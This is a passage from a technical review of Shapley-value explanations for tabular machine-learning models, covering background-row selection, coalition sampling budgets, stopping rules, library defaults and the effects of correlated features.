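Merrick and Taly give an example from Lending Club, a company that arranged personal loans. Their model predicted a 28% chance of default for a borrower with a high income, which was too high for approval. They compared this borrower first with all applicants and then only with those the model would accept:

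| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The confidence intervals were narrower than ±0.001, so sampling error cannot explain the differences. Credit score, income and debt barely distinguish this borrower from the average applicant, but they help explain why the model predicts a higher risk for this borrower than for accepted applicants. A rejected borrower who asks why others got a loan needs the comparison with accepted applicants.

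A single baseline row takes the least computation of any background, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tables rarely contain a neutral row and that the choice between zeros, means and medians can fundamentally change the attributions. Suppose the model is f = x², with x uniform between −1 and 1, and the row to explain has x = 0.5. The prediction is 0.25 and the average prediction is 1/3, so x gets an attribution of −0.08 when the background is the whole population. The mean row has x = 0 and a prediction of 0, so x gets +0.25 when that row is the background. Both attributions are exact, but they have opposite signs. In a linear model, the mean row gives the same attributions as the whole population.

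Sarpong and Commey argue that studies should report such choices along with the attributions. For a background, this means stating which population the rows represent, how the analyst selected them and how many there are. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) also note in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* that someone could abuse the freedom to choose by picking rows, or a random seed, that produce the attributions they want.

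### Summarising the data with cluster centres

If the analyst wants to compare predictions with the whole training set, a small background should reproduce that set's averages as closely as possible. K-means clustering divides the rows into K groups of similar rows and replaces each group with its centre, the average of its members. If each centre is weighted by the size of its group, the centres have the same mean as the data, which is enough for a linear model.

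For other models, the centres lose the variation inside each group. With a single feature and f = x², this hardly matters, because 100 centres cover the range from −1 to 1 finely. With ten independent features and f = x₁² + … + x₁₀², there is far more space to cover, and splitting just six of the features in half takes 2^6 = 64 groups. The centres are then at ±0.5 in those six features and at 0 in the other four. The average of x² over the centres is 0.25 for the six features and 0 for the four, when it should be 1/3 for all ten. The attributions are therefore off by 0.08 and 0.33 respectively, while 100 random rows would give a standard error of only 0.03. A real k-means run produces less regular groups but has the same shortage of centres.

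These errors also recur from run to run because the clustering produces similar groups each time, so repeating the calculation makes k-means look more reliable than it is.

The way software handles the cluster centres can also change the attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the SHAP library rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value observed for that feature, which can produce a combination of values that no row in the data has. The library's KernelSHAP then weights the centres by group size, but in the paper's tests the library's permutation method received them unweighted. A group of five unusual customers would then count as much as a group of 5,000 ordinary ones, and the attributions could be wrong even for a linear model.

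### Choosing real rows by distribution compression

Distribution compression selects a small set of real rows so that averages over the set match averages over the full data. Baniecki and colleagues apply it to explanations and call this "compress then explain". They use kernel thinning, an existing algorithm that repeatedly splits the data into two balanced halves and keeps one.

Kernel thinning selects rows to keep the maximum mean discrepancy small. This discrepancy is the largest gap, among all functions in a certain smooth family, between a function's average over the full data and its average over the selected rows. This suits Shapley values because v(S) is also an average, of the model's output over background rows that supply the values of the absent features. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the error in v(S) is at most the discrepancy times the model's largest absolute output.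 The bound uses smoothed versions of the two sets of rows, so it offers less assurance for decision trees, whose output jumps at every split.

They tested the method on neural networks for five data sets, selecting roughly the square root of the number of available rows: about 32 out of 1,000, or 128 out of 20,000. The reference was the set of attributions computed with the full validation set as background, or a large part of it. The table gives the mean absolute error over 33 repetitions for four of the data sets, in units that are comparable only within a row:

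| Data set | Features | KernelSHAP, random rows | KernelSHAP, compressed | Permutation, random rows | Permutation, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Synthetic | 20 | 13 | 8 | 15 | 11 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 23 | 14 | 25 | 17 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 23 | 67 | 41 | 72 | 48 |

For KernelSHAP on these four data sets, compression reduced the error by about 40%. Under the 1/√n rule, random sampling would need about 2.7 times as many rows for the same reduction. That fits Baniecki and colleagues' overall estimate of a two- to threefold saving, which also draws on 48 further data sets and other explanation methods. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second, while explaining 9,000 predictions with 128 rows took half an hour. Rows chosen by clustering did not consistently match the data better than random rows, and they often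 gave larger errors in the explanations.

Compression reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Compression also requires a measure of similarity between rows, which is awkward for categorical features such as occupation. Baniecki and colleagues replaced categories with numbers derived from the outcome, and suggest alternatively leaving such features out of the selection step.

### Repeating one explanation five times

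Hwang and colleagues tested how these errors affect the short lists of top features that people usually read. They used four tabular data sets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. They computed each explanation five times, keeping the trained model and the explained row fixed but using a new background of 100 rows each time. This gave ten pairs of runs for every prediction.

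They compared four ways of selecting the rows: random sampling, k-means, distribution compression, and a stratified method that takes 20 rows from each fifth of the model's predictions. The table shows how often two runs disagreed when they explained the FT-Transformer with KernelSHAP:

| Data set | Training rows | Features | Different top feature, random rows | Different top feature, compressed | Different set of top three, random rows |
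|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 790 | 16 | 4.4% | 4.9% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 313 | 8 | 5.9% | 7.3% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 36,768 | 8 | – | – | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 32.0% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a data set for predicting serious payment problems, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs that used random background rows. For 67.7% of the borrowers, the five runs did not all give the same top feature. Compression reduced these figures to 32.0% and 62.0%. On the two small data sets, Diabetes and German Credit, the top feature was much more stable and compression gave no benefit. One reason may be that 100 rows drawn without replacement make up a third of the Diabetes training set and an eighth of the German Credit one.

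Hwang and colleagues compared the distance between each pair of attribution vectors with the distance they would expect if a total attribution of 0.4 were spread over the features partly at random. Almost no pair of runs exceeded this threshold on any data set, but the test is very lenient for Give Me Some Credit. Their formula gives a threshold of about 0.125 there, while only 6.7% of the borrowers had payment problems, so most predictions and attributions are probably much smaller than the threshold. When several features have attributions of around 0.01, a change far below the threshold can reorder them.

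Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident. The FT-Transformer gave one German Credit applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk, but the top three features differed between every pair of runs. The attribution for the number of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank ranged from second to eleventh.

Some of this variation may come from KernelSHAP itself rather than the background rows. KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random when it cannot evaluate them all, and Hwang and colleagues could not fully control that randomness. The problem affects German Credit most, where they evaluated at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions. Even with all 790 training rows as the background, the top three features of the two kinds of neural network differed in about 9–13% of pairs under every selection method except k-means. The other three data sets have at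 most ten features, so the budget covered every coalition. The disagreement on Give Me Some Credit therefore most likely comes from the choice of rows. It also shrank as the background grew. With 1,600 random rows, the top three differed in 19% of pairs instead of 49%.

K-means gave nearly the same attributions in every run, but they were often far from those computed with the full training set as the background. On Give Me Some Credit, their average distance from the full-background attributions was 0.026–0.051 across the five types of model, about three to eight times the distance for random rows (0.006–0.010). The distance for compression was 0.006–0.009.

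For the neural networks, some of this distance may have another cause, because the model's reconstructed output sometimes differed between the runs with sampled rows and the run with the full background. The tree models did not have this problem. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from those found with the full background in 89% of comparisons with k-means, 16% with compression and 6% with random rows. Compression did worse than random sampling here, even though it had lower average errors in Baniecki and colleagues' tests on neural networks.

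## How many coalitions are enough

Once the background is fixed, the remaining error comes from evaluating only some of the coalitions. For both permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the budget. To turn an accuracy target into a budget, the analyst also needs the constant of proportionality, which depends on the model and the estimator. She can usually estimate it from a short trial run.

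### From a target to a budget

In permutation sampling, the standard error after n orderings is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one recorded change. A target of ε therefore requires

n = (σ/ε)²

For feature 2 in the small game f = x1 + x2·x3, σ is 0.5, so reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 unpaired orderings. Halving the error to 0.005 takes 10,000, and reducing it to 0.001 takes 250,000.

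Each ordering adds d − 1 new coalitions, because all orderings share v(∅) and v(N). The 2,500 orderings therefore take about 5,000 evaluations, while KernelSHAP needs about 4,170 for the same standard error. If x2·x3 were one term in a model with 100 features, the same 2,500 orderings would take about 250,000 evaluations. With 100 background rows, that is 25 million model queries for one prediction. With pairing, a single ordering and its reverse would give feature 2 its exact attribution, so the calculation is useful only if it is done for the estimator that the analyst runs.

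She can estimate σ from a trial run of, say, 100 orderings. If the recorded changes are roughly normal, the estimated variance, and so the budget, will typically be off by about 14%. Without a trial run, she can use 10,000 orderings, which always give a standard error of at most 0.01 for a classifier that returns a probability, because the variance is at most 1. Most models need far fewer. With the largest variances Štrumbelj and Kononenko report for each data set, from 0.03 to 0.44, the hardest feature needs between 300 and 4,400 samples for the same standard error. With their average variance of 0.001 on the arrhythmia table, a feature needs ten.

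The error from the background rows also limits how much sampling more coalitions can improve accuracy. If the rows alone give a standard error of 1 point, a coalition error of 0.5 points raises the total to only 1.12. Sampling four times as many coalitions would lower it to 1.03.

### What makes a model expensive

A model without interactions has σ = 0 for every feature under a single baseline, however large its attributions are. Interactions increase the number of coalitions needed, by an amount that depends on their strength and order. Doubling the strength of an interaction doubles σ and quadruples the number of coalitions needed for a given absolute error.

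The effect of order shows up in a product of k features that is worth 1 when all of them are present. In each ordering, the last of the k features gets the full credit, although the exact attribution of each is 1/k. The table gives the number of orderings needed for a standard error of 10% of that attribution:

| Features in the product | Unpaired orderings | Paired orderings, counting both directions |
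|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2 (exact) |
| 3 | 200 | 100 |
| 5 | 400 | 300 |
| 10 | 900 | 800 |

Pairing removes the whole cost for two features but only a ninth of it for ten.

For KernelSHAP, the number of coalitions needed depends on how far v departs from its best additive fit. Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, reduce this number by using a simple approximation of the model near the explained row. Under the marginal value function, the approximation is quadratic, and a formula gives its exact Shapley values. They estimate Shapley values for both the model and the approximation from the same coalitions, then use the error in the approximation's estimates to correct the model's. In some cases this cut the variance by as much as 90%, equivalent to sampling ten times as many coalitions.

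### Measuring the error from the run itself

In permutation sampling, the analyst can calculate the standard error directly from the recorded changes. If orderings are paired with their reverses, the analyst should first average the two results in each pair and then calculate the standard deviation of those averages. Treating all the orderings as independent can overstate or understate the standard error. For the model that returns 1 when at least two of three risk factors are present, it understates the standard error by a factor of 1.4.

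A short run can also miss rare effects. In a product of ten features, each feature changes the output in only one ordering out of ten. After 20 unpaired orderings, a given feature has a 12% chance of never having changed the output. Its estimated attribution and estimated standard error are then both zero.

For KernelSHAP, the analyst can estimate the two matrices in Mayer and Wüthrich's covariance formula from her sampled coalitions. Goldwasser and Hooker describe three other methods:

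- The bootstrap draws a new sample, with replacement, from the coalitions already evaluated, refits the regression, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the standard error without any new model queries.
- The least-squares method measures how much the model's output varies between the background rows used for each coalition, then calculates how this noise affects the fitted attributions.
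- The grouped method, which Covert and Lee introduced, splits the coalitions into separate groups and fits each group on its own. It then scales the variance between groups down to the full sample size.

The bootstrap and least-squares methods gave similar results in Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments, but the grouped method was occasionally far off. Goldwasser and Hooker split 1,000 coalitions into 20 groups, so each group had only 50 coalitions to fit tables that averaged about 20 features.

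The least-squares method has a more basic problem, because it leaves out the error from the choice of coalitions. Goldwasser and Hooker argue that this error is small because KernelSHAP has little bias, but an estimator with little bias can still vary a great deal between samples. With a single baseline row, v(S) has no noise, so the method would report zero error whichever coalitions were sampled. It probably agreed with the bootstrap because Goldwasser and Hooker used only ten background draws per coalition, so noise in v(S) made up most of the error.

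Repeating the whole run with new random coalitions avoids these difficulties. The spread between runs estimates the error of one run, and averaging the runs uses every query. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, suggest comparing a small run with a much larger one. If the large run has 100 times as many coalitions, its error is about a tenth of the small run's, so the difference between the two is mostly the small run's error. Dividing that difference by ten gives a rough estimate of the large run's error.

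### Bootstrapping a sample without repeats

An ordinary bootstrap assumes independent draws from an unlimited supply, which is wrong when the estimator never draws the same coalition twice. If the sample contains every coalition, the attributions have no sampling error, but the bootstrap estimate of that error is still above zero.

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (Aanes, 2026) proposes a "Symmetric bootstrap" that corrects the error estimate for sampling without replacement. If the sample contains n of the N coalitions of a given size, each resample leaves out (n/2)(1 − n/N) of the sampled coalitions, includes an equal number of others twice, and includes the rest once. With 20 out of 40 coalitions, it leaves out five, doubles five and keeps ten. With all 40, every resample is identical, so the reported error is zero.

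Aanes compared the Symmetric bootstrap with an existing method, the Doubled half bootstrap, and with the bootstrap in the R package shapr, which estimates conditional Shapley values. He tested them on a linear model of life expectancy, using the spread of 300 fresh runs as the true error. With five features and 14 sampled coalitions, the Doubled half bootstrap did poorly. On average, about 50 of its 300 resamples did not determine the attributions, compared with 16 for the Symmetric bootstrap. The Symmetric bootstrap's standard errors were sometimes slightly too small. With 16 features and 400 coalitions, the two methods were indistinguishable and close to the true values, while shapr's bootstrap understated the error for most features. Both tests used one data set, so they don't show how the methods perform on models with strong interactions.

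### When to stop

Covert and Lee turn the standard errors into a stopping rule. Sampling stops when

largest standard error < t × (largest attribution − smallest attribution)

with t = 0.01, for example. In the small game the attributions range from 0.5 to 1, so the largest standard error has to fall below 0.005. KernelSHAP needs about 16,700 coalitions for this, or a quarter as many with t = 0.02.

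The same rule gives a forecast. If a trial run of m₀ coalitions has a largest standard error of s and a spread of R between the attributions, the total required is about

m₀ × [ s / (t × R) ]²

Suppose 500 coalitions give s = 0.02 and R = 0.4. With t = 0.01, the target is 0.004, a fifth of the current error, so the forecast is 25 times as many coalitions, or 12,500. Covert and Lee found that such forecasts are too high on average early in a run and become more accurate as it continues. On their four data sets, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples without pairing as with it to reach the same mean squared error.

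A rule based on the spread suits a bar chart, where the longest bars set the scale, but it can be too loose for small attributions. If the attributions range from 0 to 0.5, t = 0.01 allows a standard error of 0.005, which is too large to separate 0.015 from 0.020. The rule can also be too strict when all the attributions are nearly equal, because the spread is then close to zero and sampling may continue almost indefinitely. Because the rule relies on estimated standard errors, it can stop much too early if the first few coalitions happen to fit an additive function. A minimum sample size makes this less likely.

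### What the theory guarantees

The guarantees for finite samples limit the length of the error vector, ‖φ̂ − φ‖, which is the square root of the summed squared errors over all features. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues prove that this length is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of coalitions is of order

Q/(δε²) + L × log(d/δ)

The result covers both KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP. Q is a weighted sum of the squared errors of the best additive fit, and the weights depend on the sampling rule. L measures how severely the rule undersamples any influential coalition. L is of order d for leverage sampling and d log d for KernelSHAP's rule. Sampling enough coalitions to meet the L term keeps the regression stable, and meeting the Q term as well makes the error small.

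KernelSHAP's bound is worse than leverage sampling's by at most a factor of order log d. It can be better by a factor of up to d/log d if the misses are concentrated in very small and very large coalitions. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues constructed such a model, but leverage sampling was generally more accurate in their tests with boosted trees on eight ordinary tables.

For LeverageSHAP, Liu and colleagues prove that the large-sample error formula becomes reliable once m is of order d log² d, compared with d log⁴ d for KernelSHAP. Both results assume that v stays within a fixed range and that the error given by the formula is not unusually small. With natural logarithms and the unknown constant set to 1, these sizes are:

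| Features | KernelSHAP, d log⁴ d | LeverageSHAP, d log² d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 280 | 53 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 350 |
| 100 | 45,000 | 2,100 |

At these sizes, the formula describes the error correctly, but the error can still be large if the model has strong interactions. The table also does not mean that KernelSHAP needs 21 times as many coalitions as LeverageSHAP for 100 features. In the earlier example with a single product of two features, KernelSHAP's squared error was only 1.8 times that of leverage sampling.

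Standard inequalities for an average show how much a general guarantee can overstate the budget. The table gives the number of unpaired orderings needed to estimate feature 2 in the small game to within 0.02:

| What the calculation uses | 95% probability | 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, known variance | 2,400 | 4,100 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, changes between 0 and 1 | 4,600 | 6,600 |
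| Chebyshev's inequality, known variance | 12,500 | 62,500 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, changes between −1 and 1 | 18,400 | 26,500 |

All four calculations describe the same estimator, but the inequalities give larger budgets because they must also hold for less favourable distributions. Chebyshev's inequality has the same 1/δ factor as Chen, Seshadri and colleagues' bound, so reducing the chance of failure from 5% to 1% multiplies the budget by 5, compared with 1.73 under the normal approximation.

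Because their bound omits constants and contains Q, which the analyst does not know, Chen, Seshadri and colleagues suggest comparing a small run with a large one. Musco and Witter's guarantee for LeverageSHAP also omits constants and contains an unknown quantity.

### Rankings need their own budget

Even a small error from sampling coalitions can reverse the order of close features, just as an error from the background rows can. The budget for a ranking therefore depends on the gap between the features. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give the number of samples per feature as

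n = [ z / (φ̂ᵢ − φ̂ⱼ) ]² × (σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

where z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. If both standard deviations are 0.2 and the gap is 0.01, each feature needs about 3,100 samples. A gap of 0.001 requires about 307,000. Even then, the test has only about an even chance of confirming the order, because the expected result lies exactly on the threshold. Doubling the number of samples raises the chance to about 80%.

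The formula assumes that the two estimates are independent, which holds when the analyst samples each feature separately. A full permutation pass uses the same orderings for both features, so the correct variance is that of the difference between their contributions in each ordering. In the small game, the difference between the contributions of features 2 and 3 is always 1 or −1, so its variance is 1, twice what the formula assumes. The exact attributions of these two features are equal, so neither ranks above the other, however many orderings the analyst samples.

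Goldwasser and Hooker developed two tests for the features at the top of the list. The first checks their order by testing whether the top feature really exceeds all the others, then whether the next exceeds everything below it, and so on until the first failure. The second checks only whether the top K features are the right ones, in any order. Both tests account for the apparent top features having been picked using the same sample, and they avoid the large correction that comparing every pair of features would require.

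The tests were tried on neural networks for five data sets with 12 to 30 features. Thirty rows from each data set were explained 50 times. The error rates never exceeded the chosen limits, even for KernelSHAP, whose estimates are not independent. On the German Credit data, with a 5% limit, the tests could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the rows.

An analyst who repeats an ordinary test after each batch of samples, and stops as soon as it succeeds, will make more errors than the stated rate. With ten equal batches and a 5% test, the chance of declaring a difference between two tied features is about 19%. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms to deal with this:

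- SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP and a stricter sequential test, which remains valid however often the analyst checks. It failed to confirm the order of the top five features in nine of ten combinations of data set and error limit.
- StableSHAP samples features separately. When it cannot separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new ones, using the formula above to choose how many. It confirmed the order of the top five in at least some runs on every data set.

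StableSHAP draws fresh samples for each retest, so the tests are independent, but each retest adds another chance of declaring a false order. Five independent tests, each with an error rate of up to 10%, would produce at least one false result up to 41% of the time. In the experiments, StableSHAP's highest error rates were 10% and 20%, equal to the limits. When features have very close Shapley values, capping the number of retests and reporting a tie is safer.

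### What the software does by default

The SHAP library's KernelSHAP uses 2d + 2,048 samples by default, and the documentation of another explanation library, Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, makes clear that these are subsets of features. The budget covers every coalition for up to 11 features:

| Features | Default budget | Share of all coalitions | Coalitions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,070 | 100% | 186 |
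| 12 | 2,072 | 51% | 173 |
| 20 | 2,088 | 0.2% | 104 |
| 100 | 2,248 | almost none | 22 |

Each extra feature adds only two coalitions to the budget, although in theory the budget should grow at least in proportion to the number of features, d. At this budget, for a model with 100 features and a single product of three features, the large-sample formula for paired KernelSHAP gives an error vector about a fifth as long as the attribution vector.

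Another default matters even more for wide tables. Since version 0.47.0, the library's KernelSHAP first selects ten features by a penalised regression and fits only those. With 100 features, at least 90 get an attribution of zero, and the whole difference from the average prediction is divided among the rest. Sampling more coalitions does not remove this limit. To get an attribution for every feature, an analyst has to turn off the selection with the l1_reg setting.

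The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to eight features by default. For more features, it evaluates some coalitions exhaustively and samples the rest in pairs over repeated rounds.

The shapr package adjusts the number of coalitions to the prediction. According to its manual on CRAN, it samples in rounds by default when there are more than five features, and uses a bootstrap to decide whether to continue. The help page *get_iterative_args_default* lists a starting number of 103 coalitions for ten features and 200 for 11 or more, with at most 20 rounds. According to shapr's *general usage* guide, sampling stops when every standard error is below 2% of the spread between the attributions, and there is no default limit on the total number of coalitions. If the bootstrap understates the standard errors by 20%, sampling stops with 36% fewer coalitions than the target requires.

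## What correlated features do to the attributions

When features are correlated, the conditional rule for v(S) gives a feature credit for the information it carries about the others. The marginal rule ignores that information, but it evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur.

### Two correlated features in a linear model

Take f = b1·x1 + b2·x2, where both features are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) and have correlation r. Under the conditional rule, learning x1 changes the expected value of x2 from 0 to r·x1, and learning x2 changes the expected value of x1 to r·x2. The coalition values are:

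| Coalition | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | b1·x1 | b1·x1 + r·b2·x1 |
| {2} | b2·x2 | b2·x2 + r·b1·x2 |
| {1, 2} | b1·x1 + b2·x2 | b1·x1 + b2·x2 |

Correlation does not affect the marginal attributions of a linear model, so feature 1 gets b1·x1. Under the conditional rule, feature 1 adds b1·x1 + r·b2·x1 if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds only b1·x1 − r·b1·x2, because feature 2 has already revealed part of its contribution. The average of the two is

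φ₁ = b1·x1 + (r/2)(b2·x1 − b1·x2)

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the same formula. Feature 2 gains whatever feature 1 loses, so the sum stays the same.

Now let f = x1, with the row (1, 1) and r = 0.8. The marginal attributions are (1, 0), and the conditional ones are (0.6, 0.4). Feature 2 gets 0.4 although the model never uses it, because learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected prediction from 0 to 0.8. For the row (1, −1), the conditional attributions are (1.4, −0.4), since a low x2 suggests a low x1. These nonzero attributions to feature 2 do not violate the dummy axiom, because feature 2 changes v even though it does not change f.

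In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the conditional explanation, body mass index received credit although the model did not use it, and the other features became relatively less important.

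### Credit for overlapping information

Chen, Janizek and colleagues also consider f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the row (1, 1, 1), again with standard normal features. If features 2 and 3 have correlation 0.8 and feature 1 is independent of both, the marginal attributions are (1, 2, 3) and the conditional ones are (1, 2.4, 2.6). The correlation shifts 1.2 of credit from feature 3 to feature 2 and 0.8 in the other direction. Feature 2 gains 0.4 overall because feature 3 has the larger coefficient. If the correlation were 1, both features would have conditional attributions of 2.5.

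The correlation also creates an interaction in v, although the model is additive. Learning feature 2 alone raises the expected prediction by 4.4, and learning feature 3 alone raises it by 4.6, but learning both raises it by only 5. The interaction is 5 − 4.4 − 4.6 = −4, or −2 for each feature. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls this a redundant interaction, as opposed to a synergistic one, in which the model itself combines the features.

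### Slower convergence under the conditional rule

Because of these interactions, estimates of conditional attributions have sampling error even for a linear model. In the three-feature example, the amount that feature 2 adds depends on whether feature 3 came before it:

| Correlation r | Feature 2 adds, before feature 3 | Feature 2 adds, after feature 3 | Exact attribution | Unpaired orderings for a standard error of 0.05 |
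|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1 (exact) |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.25 | 625 |
| 0.8 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 2.40 | 1,600 |

The number of orderings needed grows with the square of the correlation. This fits a simulation by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, who used the same model and row and repeated the conditional estimate 20 times with a fixed number of sampled coalitions. The estimates had no variance when the features were independent. They converged more slowly as the correlation rose, whether only features 2 and 3 were correlated or all three were.

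Paired sampling removes the sampling variance when only two features are correlated, because the interaction is then two-way. If all three features have correlation 0.8 with one another, the value function v also contains a three-way interaction, and pairing reduces the variance by only about 60% compared with the same number of independent orderings.

### Queries at combinations that never occur

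Suppose a model uses height and weight, the explained row is a tall adult, and one background row is a small child. The marginal rule then queries the model on a row with the adult's height and the child's weight. Rozenfeld gives another example, a person under 16 with a driver's licence. The training data contain no such rows, so they do not constrain the model's output on these queries.

According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal rule by default, so this problem affects many explanations of tree models too. A variant that draws each absent feature separately from its own column makes the problem worse, because it also breaks the correlations among those features. Yet the analysts in the study *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* rated that variant the clearest.

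Models that agree on all real data can have different marginal attributions because they differ on such queries. Suppose two columns of a table record the same yes-or-no fact, so that the only real rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1), each equally common. The following four models make the same prediction for every real row, and the attributions are for the row (1, 1):

| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
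|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x1·x2 | 0 | 0 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 3·x1 − 2·x2 | 3 | −2 | (1.5, −1) | (0.25, 0.25) |

*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under the conditional rule, two models' attributions differ by no more than their predictions do on real data, measured by the root-mean-square difference. Under the marginal rule, this need not be true. In one of the paper's examples, x1 and x2 are noisy copies of the same quantity. If the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.01, the predictions of the models x1 + x2 + x3 and 2·x1 + x3 typically differ by only about 0.014, but the marginal attribution of feature 2 is x2 in the first model and 0 in the second.

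*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) measured how often this changes which feature ranks first. The experiment used two normal features with correlation 0.85 and two models. The first was f = x1, and the second added 5·x2 to that output only outside a region estimated to contain 99.9% of the data. Both had a test error of 0. Under the marginal rule, feature 1 had the larger attribution in all 500 explained rows for the first model, but feature 2 had the larger attribution in more than half of those rows for the second. Such a large change is plausible because, at this correlation, about 16% of the rows made by combining x1 from one random row with x2 from another fall outside the 99.9% region.

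An audit based on marginal attributions can therefore be misleading. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) warns that such an audit may not reveal a model's dependence on sensitive features.

### How real models behave outside the data

The harm from these queries depends on the type of model. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much the predictions worsen. Shuffling produces the same kind of unrealistic rows. They simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome that depended on x1 but not on x2, then trained a random forest on 200 points. Where it had data, the forest's predictions depended mainly on x1. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, its predictions depended on both. No tree has data there, so each tree returns an average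 from a neighbouring region, and which region it uses can depend on x2.

In a larger simulation with ten features, forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three independent ones that had the same true coefficients. The linear models kept the correct order. They also extrapolate, but the true relationship in this simulation was linear everywhere.

A linear model with added interaction terms can produce extreme attributions when it extrapolates. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted one to the Boston housing data, in which the average home value is about 22.5 thousand dollars. The model explained 92% of the variance in the test data. Yet for one observation with a predicted value of 6.0, the property tax rate had an attribution of 448. For some of the queries used to compute that attribution,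 the model returned values far outside the normal range, including one of about −1,000. Such extreme outputs can also increase the sampling error, because they make the recorded changes vary more. Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect overall for a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data.

Ordinary retraining can also produce models that predict almost equally well but use correlated features differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, explain how this happens in boosted trees. The feature that the first tree splits on captures most of the signal it shares with correlated features, which leaves less for them to contribute in later trees. In their idealised model, the first feature's importance is 1/(1 − r²) times that of an equally informative feature whose correlation with it is r, or 2.8 times at r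 = 0.8. With a different random seed, the first tree can split on the other feature instead.

When two features are equally informative, retraining the model can reverse their ranking up to half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. These rankings average absolute attributions over many rows, so the figure does not apply directly to single predictions. Caraker and colleagues also prove that the conditional rule does not solve the problem when the features have equal causal effects. It brings their attributions closer, but small differences can still decide which one ranks first.

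### Attributing to groups of features

An analyst can avoid dividing credit among correlated features by measuring their combined contribution. In *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021), the players are groups of features, and all the features in a group are known or absent together. The analyst can group features by correlation or meaning. For a model of car insurance claims, Jullum and colleagues divided 23 features into personal information, driving record and details of the car. For one driver with a previously revoked licence and ten penalty points, the driving record greatly increased the predicted probability of a claim.

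Grouping also reduces the amount of computation. Putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of coalitions from about 10^15 to 32, so the analyst can evaluate them all and avoid the error from sampling coalitions.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the marginal and conditional rules give the same group attributions if the groups are independent of one another. In that case, mixing whole groups from different rows produces only realistic combinations. In the example where only features 2 and 3 are correlated, the group {2, 3} gets 5 under either rule.

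*Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) suggests computing each feature's attribution and then adding them up within each group. Here this also gives 5, but the result can differ from treating the group as one player. For f = x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, each feature gets 1/3, so the attributions for features 2 and 3 add up to 2/3. If those two features form one player, there are two players and the group gets 1/2.

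Correlation between groups can also cause a disagreement. Return to f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at (1, 1, 1), but now let all three features have correlation 0.8 with one another:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Features 2 and 3 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Conditional | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.16 | 4.16 |
| Conditional, with {2, 3} as one player | 2.56 | – | – | 3.44 |
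| Conditional, Owen value | 2.56 | 1.64 | 1.80 | 3.44 |

Grouping features 2 and 3 into one player raises feature 1's attribution from 1.84 to 2.56, because feature 1 then splits credit for the overlapping information with one other player instead of two. Conditional attributions therefore depend on how many columns record the same information.

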